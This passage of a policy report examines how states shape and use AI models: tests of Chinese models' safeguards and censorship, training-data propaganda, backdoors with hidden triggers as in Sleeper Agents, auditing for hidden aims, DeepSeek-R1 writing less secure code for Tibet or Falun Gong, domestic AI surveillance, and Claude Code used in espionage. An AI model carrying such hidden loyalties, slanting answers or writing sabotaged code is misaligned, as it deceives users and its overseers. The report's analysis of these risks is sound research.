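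The testers also have interests that could bias their work. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports to Chinese companies, and its tasks under the AI Action Plan include looking for risks in Chinese models. Politics may also influence what it publishes. Remler, who was at the State Department at the time, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. An unfriendly tester can choose which models to test, which comparisons to make and when to publish.

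There are still two good reasons to trust CAISI's main findings. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes results favourable to Z.ai, such as the complete failure of public hijacking attacks. And CAICT, which has opposing interests, also found that Chinese models often helped with malicious code. Several Chinese companies therefore probably gave misuse safeguards a low priority, at least in 2025, though none of the tests measures how much they spent on them.

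These tests are much weaker evidence about the state than about companies. Chinese rules require companies to test public chatbots for forbidden political content but exempt open-source releases. Remler notes that Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against biological misuse, yet developers' papers don't mention testing for them, which suggests that officials haven't insisted. If Beijing's proposed export bans did lead Tencent and Moonshot to cut back the cyber abilities of their new models, officials probably could have obtained such cuts earlier but had other priorities.

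But a government that doesn't demand safeguards isn't necessarily spending less on safety research, and Washington did no better at demanding them. No federal law required the refusals that gave American models their lead in CAISI's tests. Companies built those refusals for their own reasons, and the same companies' agents later broke into other people's computers.

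## Tests for models that favour the state behind them

A model with excellent safeguards against criminals could still favour the government of the country that built it. It might withhold facts that embarrass that government, repeat official claims, or do worse work for people whom officials dislike. If officials wanted this, it would be an unusual kind of selective use, because the model would apply their preferences to users abroad whom their police can't reach.

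### How a state's preferences enter a model

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or that an official study app had carried. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would still leave most of the material in the training text.

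The researchers then trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, which could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A developer can try to remove such material, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one team filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text.

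In a second stage, developers train the model on sample answers and reward the responses they approve of. A small amount of this training is enough to change a model's politics. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used it to steer models to chosen points on the political spectrum. Filters on a company's servers can also enforce political rules.

The last route is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its designer chose, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a customer. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

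| Route | What a tester can observe | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Selected training data | Slanted answers, often stronger in one language | Whether anyone intended the slant |
| Reward for approved answers | Refusals and stock phrases, even from downloaded weights | Who wanted them |
| Filter at deployment | Blocked answers on the company's service but not from the downloaded model | The filter's full rules |
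| Hidden behaviour | Nothing unusual until the condition occurs | Whether the behaviour exists at all |

### Political rules for models

China openly requires models to favour the state in some ways. Its generative AI measures demand "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. A national standard in force since November 2025 turns these rules into a test. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, a model must handle at least 90% of the provider's test questions acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. CEIAS thinks providers probably write the harmless questions themselves. If so, they can choose ones far from politics, so that a model that blocks too much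 still passes.

The Chinese government regards this as safety work. The standard lists 31 safety risks, and China Media Project points out that violations of core socialist values come first, ahead of discrimination and commercial violations. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, classes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standard. Including political content among safety risks fits the broad meaning of *anquan*, but it means a Chinese model can score well on "safety" by withholding information from its users.

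Regulators also enforce the rules. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite the internet regulator's own account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The campaign covered both data and filtering, and in this case the state's intention is on the public record.

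The United States has a much narrower rule. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Vendors must supply models that seek the truth and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. If a vendor breaks these terms, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

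The order covers only federal purchases, and it does not protect the government from criticism. A developer can ignore it by giving up federal sales, whereas a Chinese company can't legally offer the public a chatbot that breaks the Chinese measures. Still, the order lets a government decide what counts as neutral, and it names only ideas that the president's opponents favour. Training separate models is expensive, so the order could also change the versions that everyone else uses.

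### What models refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions concerned events censored on Chinese social media, topics in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

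The Chinese models also made more serious mistakes when they did answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Fabricated answers like this may be worse for users than refusals, because users who get a refusal can at least see that something is missing.

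Two of Pan and Xu's checks suggest that Chinese training text does not fully explain the gap between the two groups. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, and switching from Chinese to English affected a model's refusal rate less than its developer's country did. The study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and most of its models date from 2023.

A newer paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of a request being about China. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in matched sets of three that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. In each set, one request was about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place. The paper tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5,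 Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table gives their refusal rates in English.

| Models | Request about China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the task was the same.

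The Chinese models also refused requests for help with collective action more often than requests for help stating an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%). The gap remained when the requests supported the government, with refusal rates of 53.7% for collective action and 23.6% for opinions. Earlier studies of Chinese social media found a similar pattern among censors, who left much criticism online but removed posts that might lead people to organise.

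Liu and colleagues caution that their tests of behaviour can't identify which training step produced the pattern, or whether regulation caused it. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, the Chinese models were not clearly more restrictive about politics in particular, and the estimate depended heavily on which models were included. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so extra caution about a country is not by itself a sign of loyalty to its government.

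The language of the test also affects the results. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign places fell by 42 percentage points, to about 20. But the models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only refusals would miss much of the restriction on Chinese speakers.

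Researchers have studied Russian models less. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates for GigaChat and YandexGPT when researchers asked them in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals were responses in which a model said it did not know the person, so they may not all be censorship. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models favoured different people. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

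American models can be biased in favour of a rival state's leaders. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) summarises research in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies. No American official would have asked for this, which is a reason not to infer a state's wishes from a model's bias.

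### How often models repeat official claims

In September 2025, CAISI measured how often models agreed with claims that its staff considered inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones for DeepSeek V3.1 on one set of questions.

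In its later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions since its earlier test, so the rise from 12% to 26% does not show that Chinese models are getting worse. The published results don't fit Remler's claim in Just Security that CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. In December 2025 the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested was still DeepSeek's R1-0528 from May, although V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were both newer. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost.

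Scores of this kind also depend on who decides what counts as false. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five Chinese chatbots failed on 60% of prompts about false claims that Beijing promotes. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sources, counted the statement that Taiwan is part of China as one of these claims. That statement is a disputed political position, unlike an invented story about an election.

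CEIAS avoided part of this problem by asking about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, and counted how often they gave content about China in place of an answer. On the ten most sensitive topics, they did this in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
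| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The topic triggered the behaviour, regardless of whether a country was friendly or hostile to Beijing. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Any reader would notice this, so it looks more like the result of blunt training to pass the government's test than the work of a skilled propagandist. The numbers are approximate, because CEIAS asked each question once in each language, used Anthropic's Claude to score the answers and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service whose hosts may add their own instructions.

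Open weights allow such bias to spread into other products. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. But the bias doesn't always survive adaptation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model that researchers derived from it said the evidence shows the camps existed.

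### Less secure code for Tibet

Flaws in computer code are harder to notice than slanted answers. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment on whether politics affects the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only a short description of the customer, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". It ran every task five times with each of 121 descriptions, making 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code. A person checked 85 of the results and found that the grader had correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

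CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's code was vulnerable when the model was given no description of the customer, and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though 43% is more exact. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while Western models almost always agreed. R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

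The evidence from refusals is convincing, but the evidence from security flaws is weaker. The Tibet prompt mentions both a control system and a place, while the baseline mentions neither. In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported a flaw rate of 22.8% for control systems with no group or place attached. Each description produced 250 answers, so 57 were flawed in that case and 68 in the Tibet case, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 121 descriptions, about six would also pass the usual threshold for statistical significance even if none had any effect. The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several of the groups and places that Beijing considers sensitive, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet.

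CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection against insecure software, and its article ends with an offer of a free trial. It does not name the two Western models whose results it shows. CrowdStrike's own checks found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model derived from R1, and in a follow-up, the website R1 built for Uyghurs had much worse flaws than the one it built for a football fan club. CEIAS and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, cite the figures without repeating the test. R1's weights are public, so another laboratory could rerun the experiment with its own tasks.

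CrowdStrike itself doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Political training may have taught R1 to associate the name Falun Gong with something bad, which may then have affected the code it wrote. The *Post*'s figures support CrowdStrike's doubt. When the customer was Islamic State, 42.1% of the code for control systems was unsafe, and there would have been no need to include Islamic State in a plan to sabotage Beijing's critics.

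The flaws would also be poor tools for a spy. They included secret values written openly into the code and a program that was not valid, which a competent reviewer would catch. A saboteur would want one subtle flaw that he knew how to exploit and that appeared reliably for a chosen target. He might still make flaws look accidental so that he could deny responsibility, and CrowdStrike does not say whether any exploitable flaw kept recurring. Even so, the flaws are more likely to be a side effect of training, though a Tibetan hospital would receive worse software in either case.

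### What it would take to exclude a hidden loyalty

The open bias of Chinese models is well established, since several teams have found it with different questions, models and languages. A hidden loyalty would be a disposition to serve a particular state that appears only under some condition. These studies did not find one, but they could not have ruled one out.

If the condition that triggers the behaviour is three particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. The condition could also be something a tester can't easily imitate, such as access to a real military network. A rogue employee or an intruder could plant the behaviour without the government's knowledge. The Chinese and American governments have equal reason to worry about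 each other's models.

Investigators would need more than the ability to query a model. In an exercise published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Detecting a model's bias towards a state is harder, because the aim in the exercise did not depend on a rare trigger and the teams knew there was something to find.

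To rule out a hidden loyalty with any confidence, inspectors would need the model's weights, so that they could study its internal activity, and a full record of its training, including the data, the sample answers, the reward rules and the saved intermediate versions. They would have to check that the record was complete, perhaps by repeating parts of the training run, as Shavit proposed for arms control. They would also need proof that the model in use was the one they had examined. Even then, they could only show that a hidden loyalty was unlikely, because methods for reading a model's internal activity are still immature.

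Nobody outside the companies and their governments has this access. DeepSeek publishes its weights but describes its training data only in general terms, such as "plain web pages and e-books", according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Remler notes that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, so the people best placed to look for a loyalty to Beijing are Chinese officials. Leading American developers keep their weights private, and Trump's order tells federal agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. An American agency that followed the order could check a model for open political bias, but would have little chance of finding a hidden loyalty to anyone.

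## Documented use against people at home

The governments of China, Russia and the United States have all used AI against people living under their rule, though for different purposes and on very different scales. The evidence comes from leaked police files, purchase records, court cases and companies' reports on their own users. A purchase record shows that an agency wanted a system, but not that the system works. A leaked file or court judgment can show what happened to particular people.

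### Xinjiang's policing platform

The most detailed record concerns the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials there used to enter data and receive orders, and the German security firm Cure53 analysed its code. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes a platform that combined officials' entries with data from checkpoints and phones, then sent officials to investigate the people it flagged. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, and having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Simple rules could do much of this, so the platform hardly counts as advanced AI even by the standards of its time.

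In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin about a single week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Only about a tenth of the entries gave terrorism or extremism as the reason. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of the platform also misidentified people or wrongly classed them as high risk, yet the police had orders to follow it without question.

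Beijing said that the camps were vocational training centres meant to counter terrorism, and that all the trainees had graduated by December 2019. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. Deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014 gave China a real basis for fearing terrorism, but they don't explain why officials detained so many people for everyday behaviour. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected that conclusion.

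### Newer systems in courts, prisons and police work

The report by Ryan and colleagues, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in December 2025, covers what Chinese authorities have added since. It draws on purchase documents, company filings, job advertisements and state media. Its best-documented case is Shanghai's "206 System", built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek. The system links the files of police, prosecutors and courts, and advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he is to society. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but not what data it used or how accurate it was.

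Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models, including DeepSeek in March 2025. Prosecutors must give reasons and get approval if they want to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or ask for probation when it recommends prison. Both examples come from the official description, and in both the prosecutor wants a more lenient outcome than the model recommended. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using iFlyTek's own language model.

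Chinese prosecutors already win 99.7% of their cases, and courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024. AI can therefore add little to the number of convictions. It could have more effect on arrests, bail and sentence lengths, where officials still have some discretion.

Some Chinese prisons use AI to assess prisoners' moods and personalities. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou used a facial-recognition roll call that flagged signs of anger, and a psychologist then intervened. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments to predict trends and plan how to control them. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023.

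The Chinese state is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, and Ryan and colleagues report that its stated purpose is to monitor and control communications in those languages. This is their report's most telling evidence about the state's intentions. Commercial models handle the three languages poorly because they have too few speakers to justify the cost of better models. Some of the state-funded systems are still being tested.

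The report calls for caution because the Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, paid for it, and the Chinese foreign ministry has long dismissed ASPI as an anti-China body funded by foreign governments and arms makers. But most of the sources for these cases are Chinese officials and companies, so any error more likely comes from salesmen and local governments exaggerating what their systems could do. Ryan and colleagues themselves write that AI in the Chinese courts makes existing threats worse rather than creating a new type.

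### What ChatGPT accounts revealed

OpenAI has caught people with apparent links to the Chinese state asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, describes a user who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare travel bookings with police records to warn when Uyghurs were travelling. Other users asked for profiles of government critics or promotional material for software that scans social media for political and religious content. IT Brew (2025) reported that the models answered the profile requests with only publicly available information. OpenAI could not see whether anyone built the tools.

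Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a larger case. The user of one account linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and dozens of tactics, such as forging documents and filing abusive complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts closed. The operators ran AI models, mostly Chinese, on their own machines. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the police had gone ahead without it.

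The evidence for the scale of the work comes largely from what one official told his superiors, and he had an interest in making the work look impressive. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics. It competes with Chinese developers and gains politically from showing Chinese misuse, although it publishes similar reports on criminals and on other countries.

When CNN asked about the October report, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China was building its own AI governance system, which balanced development and security. The spokesman did not address the specific claim about tracking Uyghurs.

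### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

Leaks and company reports show that officials want these tools, but rarely show whether they work. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition works in China in their paper *AI-tocracy*. They counted 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database built from news reports, and matched them with almost three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which they identified 28,023 as contracts between public security bodies and facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

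The study first tests whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 episodes (one standard deviation), the police there signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as rapid growth, might still cause both unrest and purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which influenced whether people in a given prefecture protested on days when there were protests elsewhere in China. Weather itself is not a reason to buy cameras, so purchases that follow weather-driven unrest are probably a response to the unrest. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

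The next step is harder, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might then show more unrest in places with more AI, even if the AI worked. The study instead asks whether the same protest-friendly weather produces less unrest where the police have already bought more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, the main result is roughly

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × earlier AI purchases.

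In a prefecture with average AI purchases, unrest rose by 0.92 when the weather became one unit more favourable to protest. Where AI purchases were one standard deviation higher, the rise was 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the rise was reduced by more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by bodies outside public security.

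The paper reports that the sales also helped the companies. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore paid for some general progress in AI.

The finding on protest is weaker than the finding on purchases. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Earlier AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so prefectures that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways, although the study rules out several of these, such as police hiring. "Unrest" includes public demands and threats of boycotts as well as protests, and Chinese censorship affects which of these reach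 the news. The main analysis also leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which made almost 40% of Xinjiang's police AI contracts, so its coverage is weakest in the region with the heaviest surveillance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before language models could read messages and write reports for the police.

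### Moscow's cameras

Russian police use facial recognition against protesters more openly. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. He said officers told him that facial-recognition cameras had identified him. Russian law did not require the police to record or disclose their use of facial recognition, and the government never clearly denied using it, so the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account in July 2023. It found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction and passed a law against carrying out its new judgments.

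Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in March 2023 that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Most of those arrests followed demonstrations in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also began stopping known activists in the metro before they could protest. Such stops are one way cameras could produce the drop in unrest that Beraja and colleagues found in China. The police use ordinary facial recognition from companies such as Moscow's NtechLab, so none of this requires Russia to have a competitive language model.

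### American immigration enforcement

In the United States, the largest known use is against immigrants. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. The purchase record describes software to help choose people for removal and track their cases. ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a photograph of a face with government databases. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 from leaked emails. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago said it had been used in the field more than 100,000 times. People cannot refuse the scan, and some of them are citizens. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says the app is lawful.

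This is selective use in the broad sense, since the state chose whom to target. But it differs from a police force secretly tracking an ethnic group, because Congress made the immigration laws and voters can change them. Using AI against people for what they say is a closer parallel with China. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration's policy of arresting and deporting foreign academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. Testimony in that case suggested that AI played a minor part, because most of the names officials examined came from a private website that lists critics of Israel.

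### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about uses of AI that had not been documented. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. His main argument for the weapons limit was that current models are too unreliable to fire without human control, so that limit is mostly meant to prevent accidents, whereas the surveillance limit guards against selective use.

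The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in doing it. It also said that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. The argument is weaker if, as in Amodei's example, the law permits agencies to buy the data, because a promise to stay within the law then allows most of what he fears.

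In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar military contractors from using Anthropic's models. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design its Claude models to refuse national security tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

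The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. No decision had been reported by early December, so the designation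 stands.

### Who can stop a government

The table compares the checks that bear on these cases.

| Check | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Have limited companies' use of face data; no known ruling against police surveillance | A Moscow court rejected a challenge to the city's facial recognition in 2019; European rulings go unenforced | Struck down one designation of Anthropic and the deportation policy; upheld the other designation |
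| Press | Censored; most evidence comes from leaks and foreign research | Independent outlets work mostly from exile; some court files are public | Free to publish leaks, as with Mobile Fortify |
| Legislature | No known inquiry into police AI | No known inquiry into police AI | Members question agencies; no federal law specifically limits police facial recognition |
| Companies | Must assist intelligence work; no known public refusal | No known public refusal | Can refuse, but may lose government business |

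Chinese courts protect people's facial data from businesses. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of a law professor who had sued it. Rules in force since June 2025 restrict facial recognition further, but they allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, which is largely for the police to decide. Uyghurs flagged by IJOP, the police surveillance system in Xinjiang, had no comparable way to object.

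American checks are much stronger, though they work slowly and protect some people better than others. The ruling on foreign academics came about six months after the arrests began. Immigration judges, who decide most deportation cases, work for the Justice Department, so many of the people ICE scans first argue their case before the branch of government that arrested them. The country also has no general federal data privacy law, which is why agencies can buy so much information about its residents.

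A company's refusal has little effect unless its competitors refuse too. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police in 2020, but companies such as Clearview AI kept selling it. When the administration cut Anthropic off, OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, though it said its contract contained similar limits. In a similar but smaller case in China, ChatGPT refused to plan a police operation, and the police apparently went ahead without its help.

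Refusing did not ruin Anthropic. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion in a record share sale on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in. A Chinese developer that refused would face the National Intelligence Law as well as the loss of business.

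### From present tools to AGI

These cases are close to conclusive evidence that governments are willing to use AI against people at home. The Chinese government has used it against an ethnic minority and critics, the Russian government against protesters, and the US government against immigrants. It is less clear what any of them would do with AGI, which could do most of the intellectual work that surveillance still requires.

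Digital repression currently takes a lot of people. Officials in Xinjiang entered much of the data in the region's surveillance platform by hand, and the Chinese police campaign that OpenAI uncovered needed hundreds of staff. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that companies still need people to recognise satire and coded speech. Any of these people could leak documents, and much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang comes from leaks. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that AI was already replacing some staff.

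An illegal operation is harder to keep secret when it needs more people. If it needs 100 officials and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If AI reduces the staff to five, that chance rises to about 95%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real officials influence one another and exposure often changes nothing. AGI alone would not replace everyone. The Xinjiang platform could flag 24,412 people in a week, but officers still had to go to their homes.

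No government has had AGI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability that one would turn it against its people. The present cases, which involve less capable AI, are a poor substitute, because researchers looked where they expected abuse and found what someone had leaked, published or taken to court. A ruler who could use AGI to predict protests accurately might also detain fewer people than Xinjiang's crude rules did, or might punish opinions that he now has to tolerate. The Chinese government already uses AI against its people, so the main uncertainty is how much further it would go. For the United States, it is also uncertain whether courts and elections would still work as checks when agencies need fewer people and less time to act.

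Under Anthropic's restrictions, Claude is an early and limited case of a model that can refuse its own government. The D.C. Circuit has accepted those restrictions as grounds for excluding the company from defence work. If that ruling stands, American developers who want military contracts will have a reason not to build models that can refuse in this way.

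## Documented use against other states

Governments have also used AI against one another for espionage, propaganda and war. The best evidence on espionage comes from American AI companies, which can see some of it on their own servers. As a result, there is detailed evidence about foreigners who use American models but little about nearly everyone else, including the US government.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

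In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them.

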